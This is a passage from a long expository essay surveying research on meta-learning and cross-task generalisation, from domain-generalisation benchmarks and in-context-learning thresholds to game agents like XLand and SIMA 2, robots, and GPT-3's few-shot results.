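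Other experiments also kept the amount of data equal. *REVELIO* (2025) studies models that estimate how demanding a task, such as driving or playing a video game, is for the person doing it. Training on more activities did not generally improve estimates for a new one, but it worked much better than training on driving alone, which transferred badly. Variety therefore reduced the risk of relying on a poor source. *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that artificial domains sometimes work better than real ones, and concludes that choosing suitable domains may matter more than collecting as many as possible.

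### Why four image styles are a weak test

On this evidence, explicitly rewarding a system for generalising adds little to ordinary training on the same varied data. That counts against the simplest version of Bergman's proposal, but tests like PACS could easily miss the effect he hoped for.

PACS leaves only three styles for training, and there are only six ways to divide them into a meta-train and a meta-test group. A model can hardly learn from so few examples how domains differ in general. Bergman imagined thirty languages for a single kind of exercise, and learning to learn may need far more than thirty tasks.

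The styles also differ little. The model sorts pictures in every style into the same seven categories, such as guitars, so it never has to learn a new concept or a new kind of task, as it would in going from games to programming. The networks had usually learned from photographs beforehand, so photographs were not really an unseen style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that most of these collections are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply label a few. They suggest testing across different hospitals or cities instead.

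Domain generalisation tests a system on a new domain without giving it any examples from that domain, which is something like judging a billing clerk on her first morning. A system that failed this test could still become strong AI if it learned each new kind of work from a few examples.

A fairer trial of Bergman's idea would train two models on the same simple and complex text in many languages, plus simple Hindi, and give only one of them the reward for generalising. If the rewarded model predicted complex Hindi better, the reward would have helped. Repeating the comparison with five, ten and thirty languages would show whether the rewarded model's advantage grew with practice. This is the part of the proposal that matters most for strong AI, and a test on four image styles cannot measure it.

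## Small networks trained on very many tasks

Researchers who study learning to learn often train small networks on tasks that a computer can generate by the thousand, which offer far more variety than a few image styles. The networks are small enough to compare with an exact mathematical solution. They usually memorise the training tasks when there are few of them, but with enough tasks they may start to learn new ones from examples. Researchers can measure roughly how many tasks that takes.

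### How many examples each task needs

Jonathan Baxter worked out how training on many tasks can reduce the number of examples each one needs. In *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), which he wrote in the mid-1990s and posted online much later, a shared part of the network turns the raw input into useful features, and each task has its own output part that works from those features. If the network trains on *n* tasks at once, the number of examples it needs per task is at most roughly proportional to *a* + *b*/*n*, where the size of each output part determines *a* and the size of the shared part determines *b*. Each task needs enough examples to train its own output part, but the examples needed to train the shared part are split among all *n* tasks.

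Suppose *a* = 20 and *b* = 10,000, and ignore the constant of proportionality:

| Training tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,020 | 10,020 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 10,200 |
| 100 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |

Learning 1,000 tasks takes only three times as many examples as learning one, but each task still needs at least 20 examples, however many tasks are learned together. If the figures were swapped (*a* = 10,000 and *b* = 20), the tasks would have almost nothing in common, and training on them together would save almost no examples.

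Once the network has learned good features, it needs only about *a* examples to learn a new task. But Baxter's theorem only guarantees that the features will suit new tasks if the number of training tasks is proportional to *b*, which could mean thousands here. Baxter expects far fewer to be enough in practice, because the theorem allows for the worst case.

He tested the idea on ten-digit strings of zeros and ones, each with one to four ones. The network had to learn rules that depended only on the number of ones. After training on a single rule, it applied that rule perfectly, but its features did not separate strings with two, three and four ones, because the rule did not require that distinction. After training on thirteen tasks, with 31 examples per task, its features separated all four groups.

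Baxter calls this a form of "meta-generalization" in a longer paper, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011). It requires the new tasks to come from the same distribution as the old ones. He mentions an experiment that meets this condition, in which he and a colleague trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others. The theorem would not cover using the same measure on contracts.

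### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem in arguing that humans are not general. The theorem implies that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases, averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a learner knows the yes-or-no labels of nine objects and must guess the tenth. For every labelling in which the tenth is "yes", there is another with the same first nine labels in which the tenth is "no". If all labellings are equally likely, any method of guessing will be right half the time. Learning to learn would also be impossible, because even a million earlier problems of this kind would contain no information about the next one.

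*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem may matter little in practice. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, so nearly all possible data is close to random. The data people care about is much more regular, and neural networks tend to suit regular data.

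In Baxter's experiment, the 385 possible input strings could be labelled in 2^385 ways, but his tasks used only fourteen of those labellings. A learner that discovers this has ruled out almost all the labellings the theorem averages over. The theorem still implies that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, and assumptions learned from one family of tasks may be wrong for another.

### Learning from scrambled digits

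In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested whether an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could acquire a general learning method from its training tasks. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose a random matrix and multiplied the pixels of every image by it, which destroyed the visible shapes. They also shuffled the ten labels, so that every 3 in a task might be labelled 7.

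The network saw a series of images with their labels and had to predict the label of the next image. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it could improve only through in-context learning, by using the examples in its input. (Large language models can do this with examples in a prompt.)

When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. When trained on more, it used the examples to identify which of those tasks it was facing. It could learn new tasks only when trained on at least 8,192.

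Kirsch and colleagues then tested the network on other collections of images. The table shows its accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples. It also shows the accuracy of a network trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same examples, and of VSML, an earlier method with more built-in structure to help it generalise. Each collection has ten labels, so guessing would score about 10%.

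| Test images | Gradient descent | VSML | Kirsch and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, newly scrambled | 70.31% | 79.04% | 73.70% |
| Clothing | 50.78% | 68.49% | 62.24% |
| Japanese characters | 37.89% | 54.69% | 53.39% |
| Small colour photographs | 14.84% | 24.09% | 19.40% |
| House numbers | 10.16% | 17.45% | 14.58% |

The clothing result is better evidence of meta-generalisation than the image-style experiments. The network became better at learning about clothing as it was trained on more scramblings of digits, even though these added no clothing to the training data and so made it hardly any more similar to the test. The network even did about as well as one trained on scrambled clothing.

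The network learned little about photographs. Accuracy rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues supplied features from another network already trained on a large collection of photographs, so most of that improvement came from knowledge of the domain. All the tasks also had the same form, with a fixed input size and a fixed set of labels. The network could not have attempted a task with twenty labels or one that involved writing a sentence.

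The networks sometimes improved suddenly during training. In one run, the network made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps before its error dropped sharply. Training the network more often on one particular arrangement of labels removed this delay, apparently because it could memorise something easy first.

### The threshold in task diversity

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. The problem is like predicting the total on a shop bill from the quantities of eight goods, without knowing their prices. Earlier bills show quantities and totals, but each total is slightly wrong. In the study, a task is a set of eight hidden weights **w**, which correspond to the prices. Each example is a set of eight random numbers **x**, which correspond to the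 quantities, with an answer *y* = **w**·**x** + noise. The network sees up to sixteen examples of a task.

They chose a fixed number of tasks at random, trained a network on those alone, and tested it on new tasks from the same distribution. There are two strategies it could learn:

- **Memorising.** Compare the bills with the price list of every shop in the training data, then average the lists, giving more weight to those that fit the bills better. This gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks.
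- **Ridge regression.** Work out the prices from the bills, with a mild preference for small values. This gives the lowest possible error on new tasks.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they gradually came closer to ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more examples of each task without adding tasks. When the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, the extra examples moved the networks towards memorising and away from ridge regression, the best method for new tasks. Above the threshold, the extra examples moved them towards ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training error.

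Denser coverage of the possible tasks cannot explain this, because the memorising strategy had the same coverage and did much worse on new tasks. The threshold also grew slowly with the difficulty of the problem, from roughly 2^14 tasks for eight hidden weights to 2^15 for sixteen and 2^16 for thirty-two. The number of tasks needed to fill the space, by contrast, grows exponentially. This is encouraging for the generalisation-based approach, since nobody could collect data on every task.

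For a fixed amount of training, performance on new tasks improved smoothly as the number of tasks rose, so the change was more gradual than the word "threshold" can suggest. Only the effect of further data reversed at the threshold. Raventós and colleagues infer that performance would change abruptly only with unlimited examples of each task.

Researchers disagree about whether the general method lasts. Networks below the threshold typically came closer to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. Raventós and colleagues trained some small networks four times as long and found the same threshold, so they doubt that networks above it would memorise if trained longer. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues instead that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, and that a network passes through the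 general solution on the way to memorising. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) likewise derives a period of general ability that eventually ends, though it lasts longer when the tasks are more varied.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds in the number of tasks, which may explain both results. Networks take longer to memorise more tasks, but they develop the general method in about the same time however many there are, so past the first threshold they generalise before they memorise. Past the second, they probably lack the capacity to store all the tasks and cannot memorise them however long they train. Limited capacity would also explain why Raventós and colleagues found a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for a smaller network.

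If this carried over to large models, making a network bigger without adding variety might make it more likely to memorise. But Raventós and colleagues found that widening their larger network did not change its threshold, so the effect may level off.

### An invented language

People who have learned "skip" and "backwards" separately can understand "skip backwards". Regression does not require a network to combine ideas in this way. The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the 1980s that neural networks lack this ability. Lake and Baroni (2023) replied in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality.

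Twenty-five people were taught an invented language in which words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "wif" a green one, "dax fep" might mean three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" might mean a green circle, a red one and another green one. They studied fourteen examples and then interpreted ten new phrases, some longer than any they had studied.

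Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 small languages of this sort, each with randomly generated rules. They excluded the test language's rules from training, even in versions with different words and colours. They then fixed the network's weights and gave it the same fourteen examples as the people.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that were longer than the studied ones | 72.5% | 77.8% |

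The network's scores nearly matched people's partly because of how it was trained. Lake and Baroni deliberately added human-like mistakes to the answers it learned from, at about the rate people made them. When they used the network's single best answer to each phrase instead of sampling its answers, the best of ten training runs got everything right. People also did the task without first practising on 100,000 invented languages, as the network had, although they had used a real language all their lives.

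Lake and Baroni's training method greatly improved performance on existing tests of how well networks combine words. In one test, a network sees a single example of the command "jump" and must then follow instructions such as "jump around right twice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong, while one trained with their method got 0.22% wrong. But the method failed on every item that required longer outputs than those in training, and on every item in three categories of unfamiliar sentence structure.

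Lake and Baroni think better training tasks could fix this, since the network did handle longer answers in the invented language. They conclude that the method works when a new language resembles the training languages as a whole, even if its particular phrases are new, but that meta-learning alone will not let a standard network generalise to languages outside that range.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the method is really pre-training, because it merges many language-learning tasks into one large task. This objection resembles the commenter's objection to Bergman's proposal and seems fair, but the network still learned rules it had not seen before. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) raises a more serious objection. It gives several examples in which the trained model fails to combine words correctly, so the ability may be unreliable even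 within its own range.

### Outside the training distribution

In most of these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In regression, the angle between two tasks' weights is a natural measure of the distance between them, so researchers can control how far the new tasks are from the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers only on tasks whose weights lie within a certain angle of one direction, then tested them on tasks in every direction.

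When the training tasks extended less than about 120° from the centre, the networks did well inside the training region and worse outside it. When the training tasks extended further, the networks did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks at least 55° from any training task. Networks trained on too few different tasks failed even inside the training region.

This is real generalisation outside the training distribution, but the region left out of training was smaller than the angles suggest. With the ten weights that Goddard and colleagues used, a region reaching 120° from its centre contains about 94% of all directions. With three weights, where the change occurred at about the same angle, it contains 75%. The networks had therefore trained on a region that covered most directions, and generalised to the rest. Networks trained on a region reaching only 45°, which contains less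 than 1% of directions with ten weights, showed some ability outside it but not full performance.

Transformers handle other changes less well. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, or when the new weights were at right angles to all the training weights. Naim (2025) found in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that networks with almost perfect results on familiar polynomials did much worse when the range of inputs or functions changed. He attributes this partly to the transformer's design, which limits the size of its outputs and lets it concentrate on a few of the examples. Training on more tasks might not remove such limits.

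The kind of variety can matter more than the amount. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained one network on five types of wave, such as multiples of sin *x* and cos 2*x*. They trained another on four of these types plus one combination, formed by adding two waves. After 30 to 40 examples, the first network's average error on combinations was 0.0494 and the second's was 0.0015, about 33 times lower, although most of the combinations were new to both. Training on one combination therefore helped much more than training on a fifth wave. When combinations were formed by multiplying waves instead, training on one only about halved the error. A LLaMA-3 language model showed the same general pattern, so pre-training on large amounts of text had not taught it to combine waves.

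A network can occasionally produce something its training left out. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) trained a network on points that form the outline and eyes of a face, with no mouth. Given some points from a smiling mouth, the network generated new points along the same curve.

Tasks that require action are harder to produce in the thousands. *Vintix* (2025) describes a system that trained on 87 control tasks, most of them simulated, and could not yet handle significantly new ones. One of its better results was 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), more varied training improved results on new simulated robot environments, but these remained difficult for every method tested.

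One possible remedy is to let the system keep adjusting itself during the test. *METTA* (2026) does this by updating a network's memory with gradient steps. Its advantage over other methods was especially large on families of robot tasks that were absent from training. This is closer to the schoolteacher's situation, since her brain keeps changing after she starts work at the hospital.

### What a threshold would mean for strong AI

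If large systems have similar thresholds, progress below a threshold could be a poor guide to progress above it. A developer might add training tasks for years and see only modest gains on new tasks, then pass a threshold after which every further batch of data makes the system better at learning. Developers could not use training error to predict this change, because a network that memorises can have lower training error than one that generalises. Tests on tasks kept out of training would be more informative.

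Any such jump would extend only to the family of tasks the developer had sampled, or slightly beyond it. Kirsch and colleagues' network passed its threshold for sorting images into ten groups, and Lake and Baroni's network passed its threshold for short phrases in small languages, but neither could then do the other's task. A system that had passed a threshold for office work might learn hospital billing from a few examples but still be unable to learn boiler repair.

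How far this takes a system towards strong AI depends on whether human work forms one family of tasks or many. If most jobs share a large common part and differ in small ways, as when *b* is much larger than *a* in Baxter's formula, a system could learn the common part from some jobs and the rest with little extra training. If work divides into hundreds of families with little in common, developers would need enough varied tasks for each. Small experiments cannot show which is true, because the researchers choose the family in advance. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them, so nobody can say how far a language model is from such a threshold, or whether it has already passed one.

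## Agents trained across many games, and robots in unfamiliar homes

The small networks that learned regression or made-up languages got all their examples from a researcher. A system that acts has to gather its own examples, because its actions affect what it sees next. Researchers often train such systems on games, where mistakes do no harm and a computer can run millions of attempts.

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each board game, and other game-playing agents of that period had a similar limit. According to Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), these agents could often cope with new maps or opponents but could fail completely when the goal changed. The team tried to train a single network that could play games it had never encountered.

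### Generating worlds and goals

The XLand simulator assembles each task from a world, a game and the other players. The world is a small 3D landscape of ramps and platforms, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A landscape of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10^16 layouts.

Each game in XLand gives every player a goal built from about 200 available simple statements, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". Joining three statements with "and", and then three such groups with "or", gives more than 10^18 goals and more than 10^37 two-player games. Some familiar games fit this format, such as hide and seek, where one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay unseen. A player earns a point for every time step in which its goal holds, up to 900 in a two-minute game.

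Because the goals are logical formulas, Stooke and colleagues can measure the distance between any two of them, which nobody can do for most tasks in human work. The distance is the share of possible situations in which one goal earns a point and the other doesn't. Suppose one goal is to hold a purple sphere, and the other is to hold it while standing near a yellow one. The player may or may not be holding the purple sphere, and may or may not be near the yellow one, which makes four possible situations. The goals differ only when the player holds the purple sphere away from the yellow one, so the distance is 1/4.

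Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before the agent trained on a task, it therefore tried the task ten times, and so did a control player that moved at random. The agent trained on the task only if:

1. the agent rarely got a high score, so the task was not too easy
2. the agent usually did better than the control player, so the task was not too hard
3. the control player did badly, so the task required some skill.

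The threshold for a high score should change as the agent improves, so Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once with different thresholds and periodically replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. The first two generations of agents also earned one reward for meeting a goal and another for then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. In one test with training from scratch, the full method produced an agent that scored at least one point on 84% of held-out tasks. Without task selection or the reward for undoing goals, the agent learned nothing useful.

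The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players. It scored at least one point out of 900, which is a low bar, on 95% of these tasks, including all the ones that people could solve. It averaged 585 points on 42 handwritten tasks that it had not trained on, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

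Stooke and colleagues also trained the agent further on some new tasks. About half an hour of computing greatly improved its scores, while a network trained from scratch often failed completely. Learning a new task through brief further training is closer to how people take up new work.

### Learning within a few attempts

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, had to discover some of the rules for itself. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA and a new version of XLand in which objects can react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. The simulator can generate over 10^40 tasks and can hide some or all of the rules from the player.

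AdA attempts each task several times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial, the world returns to its starting state but AdA keeps its memory. A transformer chooses AdA's next moves using the record of what AdA saw, did and earned in earlier trials. During training, AdA earns rewards over the whole series of trials, which favours using early trials to do better in later ones. During testing, its weights stay fixed, so any improvement between trials is in-context learning.

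In one test, AdA must hold a black cube, but its simulated world starts without one. One hidden rule creates a black cube from the right pair of objects, while another destroys objects that AdA needs. In the first trials, AdA tries different pairs until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. Once it has succeeded, it collects the right objects more directly. By the eighth trial, it does nearly as well as a version of AdA given extra training on the test tasks.

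The Adaptive Agents Team selected training tasks by how badly AdA predicted its own rewards, a rough guide to how much it could still learn. They trained AdA on an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest errors, replacing tasks when they found better ones. They counted only errors in the last trial, so that a task would not stay in the archive merely because AdA was still exploring at the start. Selecting tasks this way worked much better than choosing them at random.

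The team then tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that it had not trained on, and on over 80% of them its scores rose with more trials. They also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written single-player tasks, after the people had practised the controls on 23 other tasks. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did.

The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who reported lag while playing. AdA had also trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at normal speed. It learned a new XLand task about as quickly as a person does, but it needed far more experience to acquire that ability.

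People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA sometimes went slightly beyond its training. For example, it could benefit from watching another agent play the first trial, although it had never trained with demonstrations. But in early tests, human demonstrations could not make up for limits in the tasks AdA had trained on.

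Both XLand agents operated only in simulation. The physics and controls are much the same in every XLand task, and the agents received their goals in XLand's own notation, so they could not follow an instruction in English. A new game usually combines statements that the agents had already seen in other games. The agents therefore generalised to a huge number of new combinations of a small number of familiar parts.

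### What more tasks added

The Adaptive Agents Team also tested whether a larger pool of training tasks improved AdA. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to make 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make 25 billion. With network size and amount of training held fixed, AdA scored higher on held-out tasks when trained on the larger pool.

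The difference was clearest at the 20th percentile, the score that AdA equalled or beat on 80% of tasks, so the extra tasks helped most where AdA was weakest. They also helped a larger network more than a smaller one, which the team suggests is because large networks are more likely to overfit a small pool of tasks. This fits the finding that small regression networks learned a general method only when they had enough different tasks.

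Even 25 billion tasks is a tiny fraction of the 10^40 possible, so AdA can't have improved by training on most of them. But the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the experiment shows that variety made AdA better within XLand's range, but not whether it helped beyond that range. The difficulty with tools suggests that some limits remained.

Making the network larger also helped, especially when AdA had several trials. The team tried transformers with between 6 million and 265 million parameters, and scores roughly followed a power law as size increased. But larger networks need more computation to run. When every network got the same total computation, the best one had about 57 million parameters.

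The benefit of a larger network depended on the kind of variety in training. In another experiment, the team replaced the varied landscapes with a single empty room, but added different starting positions for the objects to keep the number of tasks about the same. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones, whereas with varied landscapes scores kept rising up to at least 75 million parameters. The two groups also learned from different teacher networks at the start, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference. Still, counting tasks seems a poor way to measure variety.

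### From XLand to commercial video games

A later DeepMind project used games that people play for fun. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that watches the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. The developers started with a small version of Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it first on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. They used ten environments, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. In these games, SIMA 2 succeeded at about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

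The developers kept two games out of training, ASKA (a 2024 survival game about Vikings) and Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26.

The SIMA Team also recruited people who had played video games before, but not ASKA or Minecraft. They completed about 32% of a representative subset of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

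For these figures, the team counted only people's first attempts, because players learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. SIMA 2 may perform close to the level of a new player in the first few minutes but fall behind soon afterwards.

Neither game was entirely new to SIMA 2. Gemini had probably learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet. ASKA is more recent, but like several of the training games, it involves gathering resources, crafting, building and fighting. One of those games, Valheim, is also a survival game about Vikings. In a test less similar to the training games, a person gave SIMA 2 instructions to guide it through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player removes slime with a suction tool. SIMA 2 worked out how to use the tool from prompts on the screen. It could also navigate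 realistic landscapes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds.

SIMA 2 probably improved on SIMA 1 more because of Gemini than because it played a wider variety of games, since only one of its ten training environments was new. Gemini let SIMA 2 follow instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all the instructions in its game training were in English. It also helped SIMA 2 recognise a campfire in a game with unfamiliar graphics, which SIMA 1 struggled to do.

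Gemini's knowledge alone was not enough to play the games well. The same small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments before the game training, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%. SIMA 2's ability in new games therefore seems to depend on combining broad knowledge from text and images with motor skills from games.

The game training also weakened some of the model's existing abilities. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 19.5% lower on difficult science questions and 8.4% lower on programming. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. They are an example of the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues worry about, although SIMA 2 kept most of its earlier abilities.

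### Practising in a new game

SIMA 2 can also train itself in an unfamiliar game. One Gemini model suggests tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model uses the video to score each attempt from 0 to 100. The developers then train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. Unlike AdA's in-context learning, this changes the network's weights.

SIMA 2 at first scored above 50, the threshold for success, on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. Gemini provided both the training signal and these scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. More independent evidence of progress came from a test in which a person gave the instructions. A version that had practised on tasks chosen by Gemini got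 much further in ASKA than the original, and built a shelter within an hour.

The team then let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and tested it in natural landscapes. It also improved on most of the natural tasks, such as finding a red mushroom. This is evidence that practice in one kind of place transfers to another, although the tasks in both mainly involved finding the way to an object. It is not evidence of meta-generalisation, because the team did not compare practice in a few kinds of place with practice in many.

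### Robots and human video

Training data is harder to collect for robots than for game agents, because each hour of it takes an hour of somebody's time on a real machine. Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Like SIMA 2, these models usually start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet.

Researchers commonly test such models in surroundings that match the training data. The robotics company Physical Intelligence set a harder test for its own model in *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), running every experiment in places absent from the training data. The model performed tasks with several stages in mock homes, for controlled comparisons, and in three real homes, for the most realistic tests. These tests are close to Chollet's example of a robot that can make coffee in a random kitchen,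 although the tasks themselves could be familiar from other homes.

Training in more homes could make a robot more reliable in new ones simply because one of the training homes resembles the test home. Learning from video of people is a better test of whether varied training extends what a robot can do. Human hands look and move differently from a robot's grippers, so the robot has to transfer a skill from one body to another. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), also from Physical Intelligence, describes models that first trained on robot data of varying diversity. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with and without video of people.

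Adding human video to the training data brought no benefit when the robot data covered too few scenes, tasks and types of robot. The video began to help as the robot data became more diverse, and at the highest diversity it nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human video. The researchers' analysis suggests that varied training leads a model to represent human and robot movements similarly, so what it learns from one applies to the other.

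This is the best evidence from these agents and robots that variety in training data can extend the range of transfer. Adding variety to the robot data made the model better at learning from videos of people. If the added data had only filled gaps in the model's coverage of robot tasks, there would be no obvious reason for it to improve learning from those videos.

The robot data grew in size as well as diversity, so quantity may explain part of the effect. Some of the added robot scenes may also have resembled the test situations and made the video easier to use. A human hand picking up a cup is quite similar to a gripper picking up a cup. The result concerns a change of body and does not show that robots can move on to a different kind of work.

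### Carrying Breakout to Pong

Leonidas Doumas and colleagues took a different approach, which depends more on how a system represents what it has learned than on how many tasks it has encountered. Their model, DORA, describes a scene by the relations between objects, such as "higher than" or "right of". It learns these relations from examples and then applies them to new objects.

DORA was tested on two old video games, Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return the ball to an opponent. *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari* (2018) points out that the two games work in a very similar way but have different images, actions and rewards. A network that has learned in Breakout which patterns of pixels call for a move to the right cannot directly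 use that knowledge in Pong.

*Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018) explains how DORA applies what it learned in one game to another. While playing Breakout, DORA learns which actions go with which relations, such as moving right when the ball is to the right of the paddle. In its first game of Pong, it represents the screen using the relations it already has. It then matches "higher than" in Pong to "right of" in Breakout, and infers that it should move up when the ball is above the paddle. The same method works from Pong to Breakout.

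Puebla and Doumas (2022) report in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* that DORA, after training on only one game, Breakout, could play a second game without additional training. It could also apply relations learned from pictures of simple objects to Breakout. AdA, by contrast, needed a pool of millions or billions of tasks. This suggests that transfer does not always require a large variety of training tasks if a system represents its knowledge in a suitable form.

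However, Breakout and Pong are convenient examples because a few spatial relations describe almost everything that matters in them. It is much less obvious which relations hospital billing shares with teaching, or how a system would find them in documents and conversations. Varied training may still be the most practical way to discover such relations, as it seems to have been for the robots that learned from human video. DORA's success with one pair of games also does not show whether practising on many would make it better at finding correspondences.

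## Language models and tasks they were not trained for

A game-playing agent gets varied tasks from a simulator that somebody has to build, whereas a language model gets them from existing text, which covers most of what people do. Developers train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. They don't give it a list of tasks, but the text contains many demonstrations of them. A bilingual website may show a paragraph in French and then in English, textbooks give sums followed by their answers, and a long forum post may end with "in short" and a summary.

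When a French paragraph is followed by its English translation, a model that can translate will predict the English better than one that can't. The model also has to infer that a translation is coming, since what follows a French paragraph is usually more French. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it both for being able to do a task and for inferring from the context which task to do.

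OpenAI saw signs in GPT-2 that a language model could do tasks it was not trained for. The company had filtered the training text to leave only English, but about ten megabytes of French remained. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2 could still translate between French and English to some extent. It did much worse on other tasks, and answered only 4% of one set of factual questions correctly.

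### Learning a task from the prompt

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and tested it on more than two dozen collections of tasks without changing its weights. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot test adds one worked example, and a few-shot test usually adds between 10 and 100.

In one task, the model had to recover a word after the testers had put a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. A very short few-shot prompt for this task could look like this:

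```
g.a!r/d.e n = garden
w/i!n.t e/r = winter
p.l!a/n e.t =
```

The model handles the prompt as it would any other unfinished text:

1. It processes all three lines. In the two finished ones, the right-hand side has the same letters as the left, without the marks.
2. It gives every possible next token a probability. After an equals sign, a number would often be likely, but the earlier lines make "planet" much more likely here.
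3. The software adds a likely token to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

GPT-3 recovered about 8% of the words when it had only the instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues think the model learned this task from the prompt, because it rarely succeeded without examples and such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. But GPT-3 got fewer than 1% of words right when it had to read them backwards, even with a hundred examples.

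They also trained smaller models to find out how in-context learning depends on size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests. In TriviaQA, the models had to answer general-knowledge questions from memory, and in LAMBADA they had to predict the last word of a passage.

| Parameters | TriviaQA, zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | LAMBADA, zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
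| 125 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 42.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 63.6 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Brown and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from examples in the prompt, and suggest that larger models may be better at meta-learning. On LAMBADA, examples made the smallest model much worse and the two largest better. But on TriviaQA, the gain from examples was 15.7 points for the second-largest model and only 6.9 for the largest.

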